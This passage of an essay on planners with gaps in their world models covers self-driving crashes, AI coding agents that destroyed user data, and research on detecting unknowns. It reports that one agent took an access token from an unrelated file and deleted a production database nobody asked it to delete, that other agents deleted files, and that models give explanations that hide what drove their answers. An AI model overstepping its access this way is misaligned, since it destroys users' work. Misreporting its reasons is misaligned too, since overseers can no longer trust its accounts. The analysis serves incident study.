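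The system first classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past movement and a goal typical of its class. The goal for a vehicle in a lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system predicted that they would stay where they were.

The system also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation. The nearest crosswalk to Herzberg was 380 feet away. The system could infer from a person's speed that she was crossing the road, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Whenever it reclassified an object, it also discarded the record of the object's past positions.

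| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
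| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

For 4.4 seconds, while the car covered about 290 feet, the software recorded Herzberg, a woman walking across the road, as a series of new objects, none of them crossing. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but it didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and the system wasn't designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of one. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

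The software didn't warn the human operator until the last moment, although its classifications of what was ahead had been changing for several seconds. An engineer could have programmed it to treat those changes as a sign of uncertainty and slow down. Instead, each time the classification changed, the software discarded the evidence that Herzberg was moving.

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and its training covered them. But according to the investigation, as quoted in Fortune (2019), "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to compensate for this omission.

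The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it. It also blamed Uber's safety management, which rarely checked on operators and had reduced their number from two per car to one. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and later tests suggested that it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, as a factor.

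The car did nothing while there was still time to stop because of the gap in its model, and later failures meant that nothing else stopped it. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is the same kind of test as adding a missing fact to a model and seeing whether the plan changes. But Uber ran the test itself, and the new software did more than allow for jaywalking. It also classified objects more accurately and kept their history when their class changed. If the old software had recognised Herzberg consistently, it might have predicted her path without any notion of jaywalking, so that omission may not have been the decisive one.

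### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise commissioned a law firm to write a report, which included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline.

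| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened | What the taxi's system did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The woman was in the next lane, with the Nissan approaching | Predicted paths for both that could meet, but did not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | Kept its speed |
| −2.0 | She was still against the Nissan | Lost track of her, then recognised her only intermittently |
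| −0.78 | She entered the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead | Did not brake |
| −0.25 | She was directly in front | Detected something in the way and sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front of the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph | Recorded a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Continued braking |
| 1.8 | The taxi stopped | Began to pull over almost at once |
| 5.8 | A wheel was slipping against her legs | Registered a fault and began to stop |
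| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet | Remained stopped |

After a collision, the system was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop out of the way of traffic. According to a recall notice Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the cars would pull over or stay put depending on factors such as where the impact was and who was involved. The taxi had recorded a side impact, so it pulled over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also found a location error. The system didn't recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

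The taxi's system was wrong about the type of impact, the car's position, and where the woman was. If it had been right about any one of these, the taxi might have stayed still. The third error was the most serious. In Dennett's story, R1 had at least stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon, but the taxi's system had no record of a person under the car, so pulling over was a sensible plan given what it did represent.

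The car began carrying out that plan about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. According to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report, the car stopped because the system mistook the slipping wheel for a faulty speed sensor. It might otherwise have gone as far as 100 feet.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much to expect of the car before the impact. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident (Carrier Management, 2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that, in Exponent's view, the car had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Koopman replies that a car able to track both should have noticed that they were about to collide. He also cites Exponent's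 calculation that the car would have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Exponent itself listed the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor. Koopman seems right that the car could have done better, but few human drivers would have reacted within 0.78 seconds.

The dragging is less open to dispute. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the system briefly detected them but did not identify them. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and stopped to look.

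Exponent found no faults in the hardware, which rules out a broken sensor. The roof-mounted laser sensors could detect little of the woman so close to the car, which contributed to the car misclassifying the collision as a side impact. The camera, however, captured the information they missed. Koopman also blames Cruise's safety management, arguing that the company removed human supervisors from its cars too early and should have made the car wait for remote staff before moving after a collision. He suggests that public anger over stalled robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to get cars out of the way quickly.

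Because of these decisions, an error in the model was enough to move the car, and the error made moving look safe. The decisions also led to much of what happened to Cruise afterwards. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's early reports to some regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit that month. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Koopman's account is limited because it relies on documents that the company paid for and partly redacted.

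### The trouble with choosing cases by their outcome

These four cases are well documented because they ended badly. They show that a gap in a model can contribute to serious harm, but even a larger collection of disasters would not tell us how often it does. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 plans leave out something important. The table compares a world where such omissions are usually harmless with one where they usually cause harm.

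| | Omissions rarely cause disaster | Omissions often cause disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters among the 2,000 plans with an omission | 20 | 1,000 |
| Disasters among the other 8,000 plans | 4 | 200 |
| Share of disasters that involve an omission | 83% | 83% |
| Chance that a plan with an omission ends in disaster | 1% | 50% |

In either world, someone who studied only the disasters would find an omission behind five out of six of them. To tell the two worlds apart, researchers would have to count the plans that left something out and turned out fine, and hardly anybody investigates those. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route tens of thousands of times before the crash, presumably with much the same software gap on many of those trips. The sparrow campaign also targeted rats, flies and mosquitoes, and Frank and colleagues report relatively little controversy about those.

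Even when a company counts its successes, one accident gives only a rough idea of the rate. According to Luu's notes, the Cruise crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. With one injury in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in about 200 million miles to one in 900,000. That rate also includes pedestrian injuries from all causes, not just gaps in the model.

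Selection also distorts the evidence about warnings. In all four cases the missing information was available, whether from a biologist, an inshore fisher, a test driver or a camera on the side of the car. Investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster but rarely count the warnings that came to nothing, so these cases don't show that planners could usually avoid such failures by listening. Zhu Xi was right about the sparrows, but a government that halted every plan a scientist objected to would also halt many good ones. Omissions that nobody noticed in advance are harder to reconstruct, so they may be more common than these cases suggest. The lithium-7 reaction at Castle Bravo was closer to this kind of omission.

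Choosing cases by their outcome is less of a problem for estimating how much harm the omission caused within each case. Frank and colleagues compared counties that suited sparrows with counties that didn't during the same famine, so their estimate doesn't depend on how rare such famines are. The other three cases don't allow such a comparison, because there was only one northern cod stock and each crash happened once.

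## Do AI agents built on language models fail in this way?

AI agents built on language models have acted on false assumptions about their surroundings, and users have lost data as a result. It is harder to establish whether those agents had no way to find the relevant fact or didn't look for it.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Connected to tools, it becomes an agent that can run commands, edit files or send requests to other computers, and read the results. The self-driving cars had separate software for predicting what other road users would do, but a language-model agent usually has no such component. Its expectations about what a command will do come from the model's training, the text it has been given, and the output of its tools.

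### Where the agent's world model comes from

Training gives an agent general knowledge, such as what a command to delete a folder does. This knowledge stops at the date the developer collected the training data, and it seldom covers any one user's computer. It can also be right about one way of doing something and wrong about another. Until April 2026, the cloud company Railway, which hosts other companies' software and data, gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion they made on its website. If a program sent the request directly, the deletion was immediate and permanent, as a Railway employee told a customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. An agent that had learned only about the 48 hours would have wrongly expected that it could undo a deletion it had requested directly. Railway has since changed the rule, so an agent that learned the old one would now wrongly expect such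 a deletion to be permanent.

The model gets the details of a particular task from its context, which is the text it receives as input. This includes the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened and a record of its earlier steps. The context has a limited length, so the software may shorten or drop earlier parts on long tasks. Files also contain only what somebody wrote in them, so a file with a password in it may not explain what the password unlocks.

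An agent can use tools to check the current state of the computer, but the result covers only what the agent asked about and goes out of date when something changes. The result may also be incomplete. In a discussion on frontpage, a site that copies threads from the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user described coding agents that did not detect that a command had failed, or that received only a useless fragment of its output.

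Investigators have to infer gaps in such an agent's world model from what the agent writes and does, and the same behaviour can have several causes. They can't directly inspect which states and effects the model includes. In Uber's case, investigators could find out how the software treated pedestrians away from crosswalks because engineers had designed that treatment.

### The files that Gemini CLI lost

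In July 2025 a product manager named Anuraag Gupta tried Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a folder of coding experiments. According to a report quoted on Slashdot, he asked it to move the files to a new folder and then couldn't find that folder on his desktop. After several failed searches, the agent told him that the files were gone.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarises Gupta's explanation, and the discussion on frontpage quotes parts of it in more detail:

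1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder next to the old one, and the command failed.
2. The agent carried on as though the folder existed and ran commands to move the files into it.
3. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command can rename a file instead of moving it. Each file therefore took the name "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the one before.
4. Only the last file survived.

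If this is right, the agent's world model had one error, a folder that didn't exist, and everything the agent did afterwards depended on that error. The move commands would have been correct if the folder had been there.

The third and fourth steps are doubtful. Gupta said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written his analysis with AI's help. Commenters objected that Windows refuses to move several files at once to a single file name. One added that a file called "anuraag_xyz project" should have been left behind but did not appear in the recorded output. Another suggested that the move had worked and the agent had then searched in the wrong place, but that doesn't explain why Gupta found no new folder on his desktop. The commenters also disagreed about how the move command behaves, so how the files disappeared remains unclear.

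Even the first step, that the command to create the folder failed, is partly a guess. The agent wrote that the command had "likely failed silently", and Gupta's explanation agrees. There is better evidence that the agent kept moving files without confirming that the destination existed. According to its own messages, it could see only files inside the project folder, so its usual file tools would not have shown the destination. But it had just run a command that referred to a location outside that folder, and it could have tried another to list what was there. It could also have moved one file first and looked for it.

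### The database that PocketOS lost

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the database holding its customers' records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the company's side. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the side of Railway, which stored the data. The two accounts agree about the request that deleted the database.

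The agent was part of Cursor, a program for writing code, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, rather than the production environment, which customers use. According to Crane, the agent found that two sets of login details didn't match and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.

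To do so, it needed an access token, a long password that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to manage its web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request naming the volume to delete, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the production database. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

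Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume and had not read Railway's documentation on the subject. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the ID of a volume that held production data.

The next morning, a Saturday, rental companies could no longer see the bookings of arriving customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports.

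### Why one request could do so much

An agent's mistake caused the deletion, but it could not have done this much damage without several decisions by Railway and PocketOS.

The token allowed far more than PocketOS needed. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that it offered tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would presumably have stopped this request.

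Railway's 48-hour period for undoing deletions also didn't cover the agent's request, because the request came from a program. Abdelwahab says Railway has now extended the period to such requests. If it had covered them in April, the agent would still have made the same mistake, but PocketOS could have undone the deletion as soon as somebody noticed.

PocketOS's recent backups disappeared along with the database. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists this among the feature's limitations: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane had not realised this. Railway did keep separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters, but Abdelwahab says that the request also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Crane's world model was therefore incomplete too, because Crane's plan for recovering from an accident did not account for one accident removing both the data and the backups.

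People can make this mistake without an agent. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a Railway customer describes trying to delete one of two conflicting volumes and deleting the wrong one, which held the production data. The customer used the same kind of request on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident.

Commenters on Hacker News mostly blamed Crane for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it and for having no recent backup outside Railway. Crane's account puts nearly all the blame on Cursor and Railway, and both Crane and Abdelwahab had reputations to protect. But each also admits facts that reflect badly on their own side, such as the age of PocketOS's only usable backup and the missing 48-hour period. These admissions are the most reliable parts of their accounts.

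### Two later reports

Two similar reports from 2026 have less support, because each depends on one user's post on Reddit.

In July, a developer reported that Claude Opus 5 had emptied the live database of a personal website. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026), the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to fix problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. Prisma can make comparisons using a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared entirely because the outdated instructions for rebuilding the database didn't mention them. The developer recovered most of the data from backups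 and other sources.

Antipov concludes that the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one, which would be a wrong value in its world model. An agent that knew the database was live could have run the same command if it didn't know that Prisma would empty it. Its world model would then be missing an effect of a known action. Labelling the database more clearly would help only if the agent had mistaken it for a temporary one.

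In September, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 original files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But the test folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but here pointed to the original files. When the agent cleared out the test folder, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 originals along with some 7,300 files that were meant to be deleted. It also destroyed the stored history that the developer could have used to restore the originals. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the same figures, but it relies on the same Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

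Dennett's robot R1 made a similar mistake, but R1 had stored the relevant fact. It is unclear whether anything in Claude Code's context identified the folders as junctions.

### Three explanations

At least three explanations are possible when an agent does something destructive. It may have lacked a relevant fact, had an easy way to find that fact but not used it, or known a rule against the action and broken it. More than one of these can be true of the same incident.

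| Incident | Fact apparently missing | Possible check | Relevant instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The new folder did not exist | List the folder, or move one file first | None reported |
| PocketOS | The volume held production data | Look up what was using the volume | Never guess; run no destructive git commands unless asked |
| Live website database | The database was live, or Prisma would empty it | Read the address or Prisma's documentation | None reported |
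| 48,000 deleted files | The test folder contained links to the originals | Search for links before deleting | Leave the originals alone |

If the first explanation is right and the agent's world model lacked the fact, supplying it should change the plan. An engineer could test this by rebuilding the environment with disposable data and running the agent many times, with and without the fact in its instructions. If the deletions stopped when the agent had the fact, the gap in its world model was probably the cause. A single incident can't settle the question, partly because language models can respond differently to the same input.

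The second explanation seems to fit PocketOS best. The agent's token gave access to the whole account, so the agent could probably have looked up on Railway what the volume was for. If checking took one minute and deleting the wrong volume destroyed 1,000 hours of work, the check would be worth making whenever the chance of error was greater than one in 60,000. A planner that weighed the minute against the expected loss, and gave the danger any realistic probability, would have checked. Either the agent's plan left out the possibility that the volume was shared, which would make it an unknown unknown for the agent, or the agent wasn't making this comparison.

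A language model trained on large amounts of text about software has almost certainly learned what "staging" and "production" mean, though Abdelwahab suggests that agents often don't know the difference or have a wrong model of it. If the agent's own explanation is right, it even relied on the difference, since it expected a deletion in staging to leave production alone. It didn't know that deleting this particular volume would affect production.

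The third explanation is less straightforward than Crane suggests. He writes that the agent admitted to breaking every safety rule it had been given, but the one rule it quoted about destructive actions concerned git, a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, though it did violate the rule's evident purpose. The instruction never to guess has a different weakness, because an agent can follow it only if it recognises that it is guessing. In the case of the 48,000 files, the agent may not have knowingly broken any rule, since the folder it was clearing looked like a copy.

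Missing facts explain only part of what the PocketOS agent did. It used a token from an unrelated file and deleted storage that nobody had asked it to delete. Both actions would have been overreach even if the volume had contained only test data. Adding the missing fact to its model might have saved the database, but the agent would still have been willing to use whatever access it found.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

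In his title, Crane called the agent's reply a confession, but commenters on Hacker News rejected the word. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model writes a new text that fits the conversation so far. Here the conversation included the rules, the deletion and an upset customer, so a detailed admission of guilt was a natural continuation, whatever had led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also warns readers to be sceptical of details that come from the chatbot.

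Controlled experiments support this caution. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In one version, the correct answer to every sample question was option A. The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the models wrote plausible reasons for their wrong answers without mentioning the cues. Both models are now old, and they gave their reasons before answering. But an explanation written after an action has even less connection with what produced the action.

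Such explanations still have some use. One commenter on frontpage pointed out that the agent can read its context faster than a person and may notice that a command's output was missing or cut short, which the user can then check in the record. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a complete log would confirm or refute that. But a log could confirm that it "guessed" the deletion would be limited to staging only if the agent had written this down before acting.

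### Tests with missing information

Experiments make up for some of these weaknesses because the researchers know what information they withheld. The tests below used models from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to current agents.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness*, studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. They define "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks of three types. In some, the agent had to consider its surroundings to see that the request was a bad idea. Others were ambiguous, so the agent had to make an assumption or ask. The rest had contradictory or impossible goals.

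Across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, agents showed blind goal-directedness in an average of 80.8% of tasks. Another language model judged the results and agreed with human judges in about 94% of the cases compared. Instructing the agents to be more careful lowered the rate, but the risk remained substantial.

The 80.8% figure can't be used to estimate how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the researchers designed every task to provoke this behaviour. It also combines different failures. An agent that guesses what an ambiguous instruction means is missing a fact, while one that ignores a warning on the screen has the fact but doesn't use it. Shayegani and colleagues also found some agents whose written reasoning didn't match their actions, and others that justified an action simply because the user had requested it. Better information alone would probably not help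 in those cases.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test, *AbstentionBench*, in which they gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions had no definite answer because they rested on a false premise, concerned something nobody knows, or left out necessary information. The researchers made some of the questions with missing information by removing the background from ordinary maths and science problems. For example, they might ask how many apples Mary has left without giving the number she had at the start. The model should respond by pointing out what is missing.

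The models often answered anyway. Training models to work through a problem at length before answering made them worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in maths and science. This may be because such training usually rewards correct answers to answerable questions, so models get little practice in declining. Carefully written instructions helped but did not solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* tests answers rather than actions, so an invented fact does no damage in the test. An agent that fills in a missing fact in the same way may then run a command that depends on it.

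An agent may also recognise that information is missing without being able to work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that lacked a single fact and asked them to choose the question that would supply it. The models did well on school maths, but they chose the right question only 40–50% of the time on logic problems and on planning problems with an incompletely described starting state. They had difficulty choosing the question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

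In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested agents under conditions closer to those of the incidents. They removed details from descriptions of real software faults and had agents try to repair the faults. In some runs, the agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The agents had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, but when they asked questions, they obtained useful information and repaired considerably more of the faults.

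## Can a planner find out what its model leaves out?

Asking questions helped the coding agents because the simulated user knew exactly which details were missing. Outside such tests, often nobody knows what a model leaves out. A planner can still look for signs of a gap in its own records and in observations its model did not predict. It can also run experiments or learn from people who see more than it does.

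### Estimating how much is unseen

Suppose a planner estimates probabilities by counting past events. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, this gives all the probability to things it has already observed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types". But the records do contain a clue to how much is missing, which is the number of kinds of event that appear exactly once. If N₁ is that number and n is the number of observations, then

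chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

If 30 kinds of event appear exactly once among 10,000 observations, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 0.3%. Over 1,000 further events, the chance of at least one new kind is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. One way to see why it works is to set aside one of the 10,000 observations at random. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if that kind appeared exactly once, which is true of 30 observations in 10,000. So after 9,999 observations, the next one is of a new kind 0.3% of the time on average,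 and the chance is nearly the same after 10,000.

The estimate has a margin of error, which also depends on N₂, the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. One of the 95% intervals that Chang and colleagues compare is

[N₁ ± 1.96 √(N₁ + 2N₂)] / n

With N₁ = 30 and N₂ = 20, the interval runs from 0.14% to 0.46%, so the chance of something new in the next 1,000 events could be anywhere from 74% to 99%. If no kind appears exactly once or twice, the interval shrinks to zero, and a planner that relied on it would conclude that it had seen everything. Another interval in their comparison avoids this, because its upper limit in that case would be about 0.04% for 10,000 observations.

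Small samples give much rougher estimates. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 0.20. This is close to the true value of 0.21, but one more or one fewer meaning that appears once would have moved the estimate by 0.07, and the interval above runs from 0 to 0.55.

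The larger problem for a planner is that the estimate describes the source that produced the observations, and a new plan can change that source. *NOVA* (2026), a study of the limits of automated discovery, applies the estimate only to samples drawn independently from the current source. Suppose the 10,000 observations are alarms at the chemical plant whose planner wants to cut power to a backup pump that its model omits. The estimate of 0.3% is for the plant with the pump running. With the pump off, new kinds of alarms might become common, and the log does not show how common.

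The estimate also measures the frequency of new kinds of alarm, not their severity. The next one could be a jammed door or a burst tank. The log of a plant that is still running cannot include an explosion that would have destroyed the plant. What counts as a new kind also depends on what the planner records. If a sprinkler controller records only "soil still dry after watering", it cannot distinguish a dry well from a blocked nozzle. So although a high estimate is a good reason to gather more data before acting, a low one is weak evidence that a new plan is safe.

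### Noticing surprises

An anomaly detector looks for observations that don't fit the model or the data it learned from. For a planner, one measure of surprise is

surprise = −log P(observation | earlier observation, action)

where the model supplies the probability. Suppose the sprinkler controller predicts that ten minutes of watering will raise soil moisture by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1. If the well is dry, the moisture doesn't rise at all, which is ten standard deviations from the prediction. The controller can stop and alert the owner, even though its model has no variable for the well.

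This works only if the omitted system affects something the planner measures. When the sprinkler floods a neighbour's cellar, the garden's soil moisture still matches the model's prediction, so the planner detects no error. One remedy is to measure more than the task requires, for instance with a water sensor in the cellar. In the Future of Life Institute's research proposal *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and his team proposed this approach for AI systems, which would consider as many variables as possible to detect anomalies and unknown side effects. MuZero's model does the opposite, keeping only what helps it predict rewards and values.

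More sensors also mean more false alarms. If each sensor gives normally distributed readings and raises an alarm at three standard deviations, it gives a false alarm on about 0.27% of readings. With 100 independent sensors, at least one gives a false alarm 24% of the time. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations lowers that figure to 0.6%, but the system then misses smaller changes. It also misses changes in places where nobody thought to put a sensor, such as a cellar.

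Detecting new kinds of object is harder still. One image classifier, built for monitoring the health of streams, could recognise 54 groups of freshwater insects. It assigned every picture to one of the 54, including pictures of leaves and twigs. Its developers tried rejecting pictures when the classifier had low confidence. It rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the new objects at the setting where these two error rates were equal. In another test, a detector learned the letters A and B and then had to flag other letters as new. It could miss fewer than 5% of the new letters only by falsely flagging half of the As and Bs.

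These results are about a decade old, but they illustrate how false alarms can outnumber correct ones for any detector of rare events. If 30 of 10,000 events are new and a detector performs as it did in the letter test, it will catch about 28 of the new events and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still raise about 100. Operators who get that many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms.

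Low confidence is an unreliable sign of novelty because a model can be confident about kinds of input that are new to it. Boult et al. (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, write that "uncertain is not unknown". They judged the techniques of the time insufficient for handling unknown inputs, especially in deep networks. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, lists deep anomaly detection and near-miss detection among the areas of progress since 2016. Near misses are valuable because they can expose a gap in the model before anyone gets hurt.

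A surprising observation normally comes after the action that caused it. A planner can respond by stopping a plan that does its damage gradually, but when an agent deletes a database with one command, the data are already gone by the time it observes anything surprising.

### Learning from people who see more

People can often see what a planner's model omits, but they have limited time, so the planner needs a way to choose which cases they check. An early method by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues searched for the unknown unknowns of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes how the method first groups similar inputs. It then treats each group like a slot machine with unknown odds of winning, where a win is finding a mistake, and checks more inputs from the groups that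 have produced the most mistakes.

For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and all the mistakes fall in one group that makes up a tenth of the data. Someone who checks 100 inputs at random will find one mistake on average, compared with ten if they check 100 inputs from that group. But if the mistakes are spread evenly over the groups, searching by group does no better than checking at random.

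Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that act, which is harder because an agent's situations depend on one another, several actions may be acceptable, and one mistake may be catastrophic. Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car cannot tell whether an ambulance is present, so it confidently keeps driving. They say an agent has a blind spot when different real situations look the same to it and the action it chooses would be unacceptable in at least one of them.

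The agent learns about its blind spots from an expert who sees the full situation. If the expert rejects the agent's action even once, that situation is a blind spot. The situation may still be a blind spot after 50 approvals, because something that would make the action wrong, such as an approaching ambulance, may not have come up yet. An algorithm estimates how unreliable the expert's judgments are as labels, and a classifier then learns to predict blind spots in situations the agent has not encountered. The agent asks for help whenever the classifier predicts one.

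They tested this on two simple video games. In one, based on Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. Flying high near a copper pipe is dangerous, but the agent cannot see what the pipes are made of. The expert either corrected the agent as it flew or demonstrated the task. The table gives the results for a lenient expert, who objected only to the worse mistakes.

| When the agent asked for help | Average reward | Share of decisions on which it asked |
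|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never | −316.2 | 0% |
| At blind spots learned from corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186.5 | 23% |
| The same, after the expert said which differences from its own actions were acceptable | −373.5 | 5% |

With corrections, the agent recovered about 58% of the difference between never asking and always asking, while asking only one time in seven. The agent in the last row did worse than one that never asked, because the expert flew low from the start and so never demonstrated the dangerous situations. When the expert then approved the agent's early actions, the agent stopped asking, flew high, and got into the situations that the demonstrations had left out.

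The expert in these tests was a program trained on the true version of the game, so the results don't show how well people would do. The method also assumes that the agent can see something that tends to accompany its blind spots. For example, an ambulance is larger than most cars, so a self-driving car might learn to ask for help near large vehicles. If nothing visible distinguishes the dangerous cases, the agent has to ask everywhere or risk missing them.

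By 2025, researchers were testing agents that could ask a user questions in words, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did with software repair. Asking removes the need for thousands of labels, but the agent still has to recognise that its information is incomplete, and the agents in those tests did this poorly. The person may also share the planner's gap. For example, no expert corrected the yield estimate for the Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll, because the experts were the bomb's own designers.

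### Exploring for unknown actions

A planner can also devote effort to searching for things it doesn't know about. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) shows when such a search succeeds. In the paper, a planner faces a Markov decision process but is initially aware of only some of the states and actions. It can take a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the planner did not know it could take. A video game player, for example, might discover that an unfamiliar combination of keys does something useful.

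The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th attempt finds a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered and the first t − 1 attempts found nothing. D can rise or fall as the attempts go on. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failed attempt rules out a spot, but it may fall for someone looking for a mathematical proof, who may grow more doubtful that one exists.

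Whether the planner can learn to act nearly as well as a fully informed one depends on the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + …, for the case where one action remains to be found. If every term is below 1 and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal results. If the sum is infinite, some algorithm can, and its speed depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, the planner can learn in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed rises no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem and the precision required. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm, the time needed can rise exponentially.

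| Chance that attempt t succeeds | Attempts for a 90% chance of discovery | Attempts for a 99% chance | Near-optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 230 | 459 | Polynomial time |
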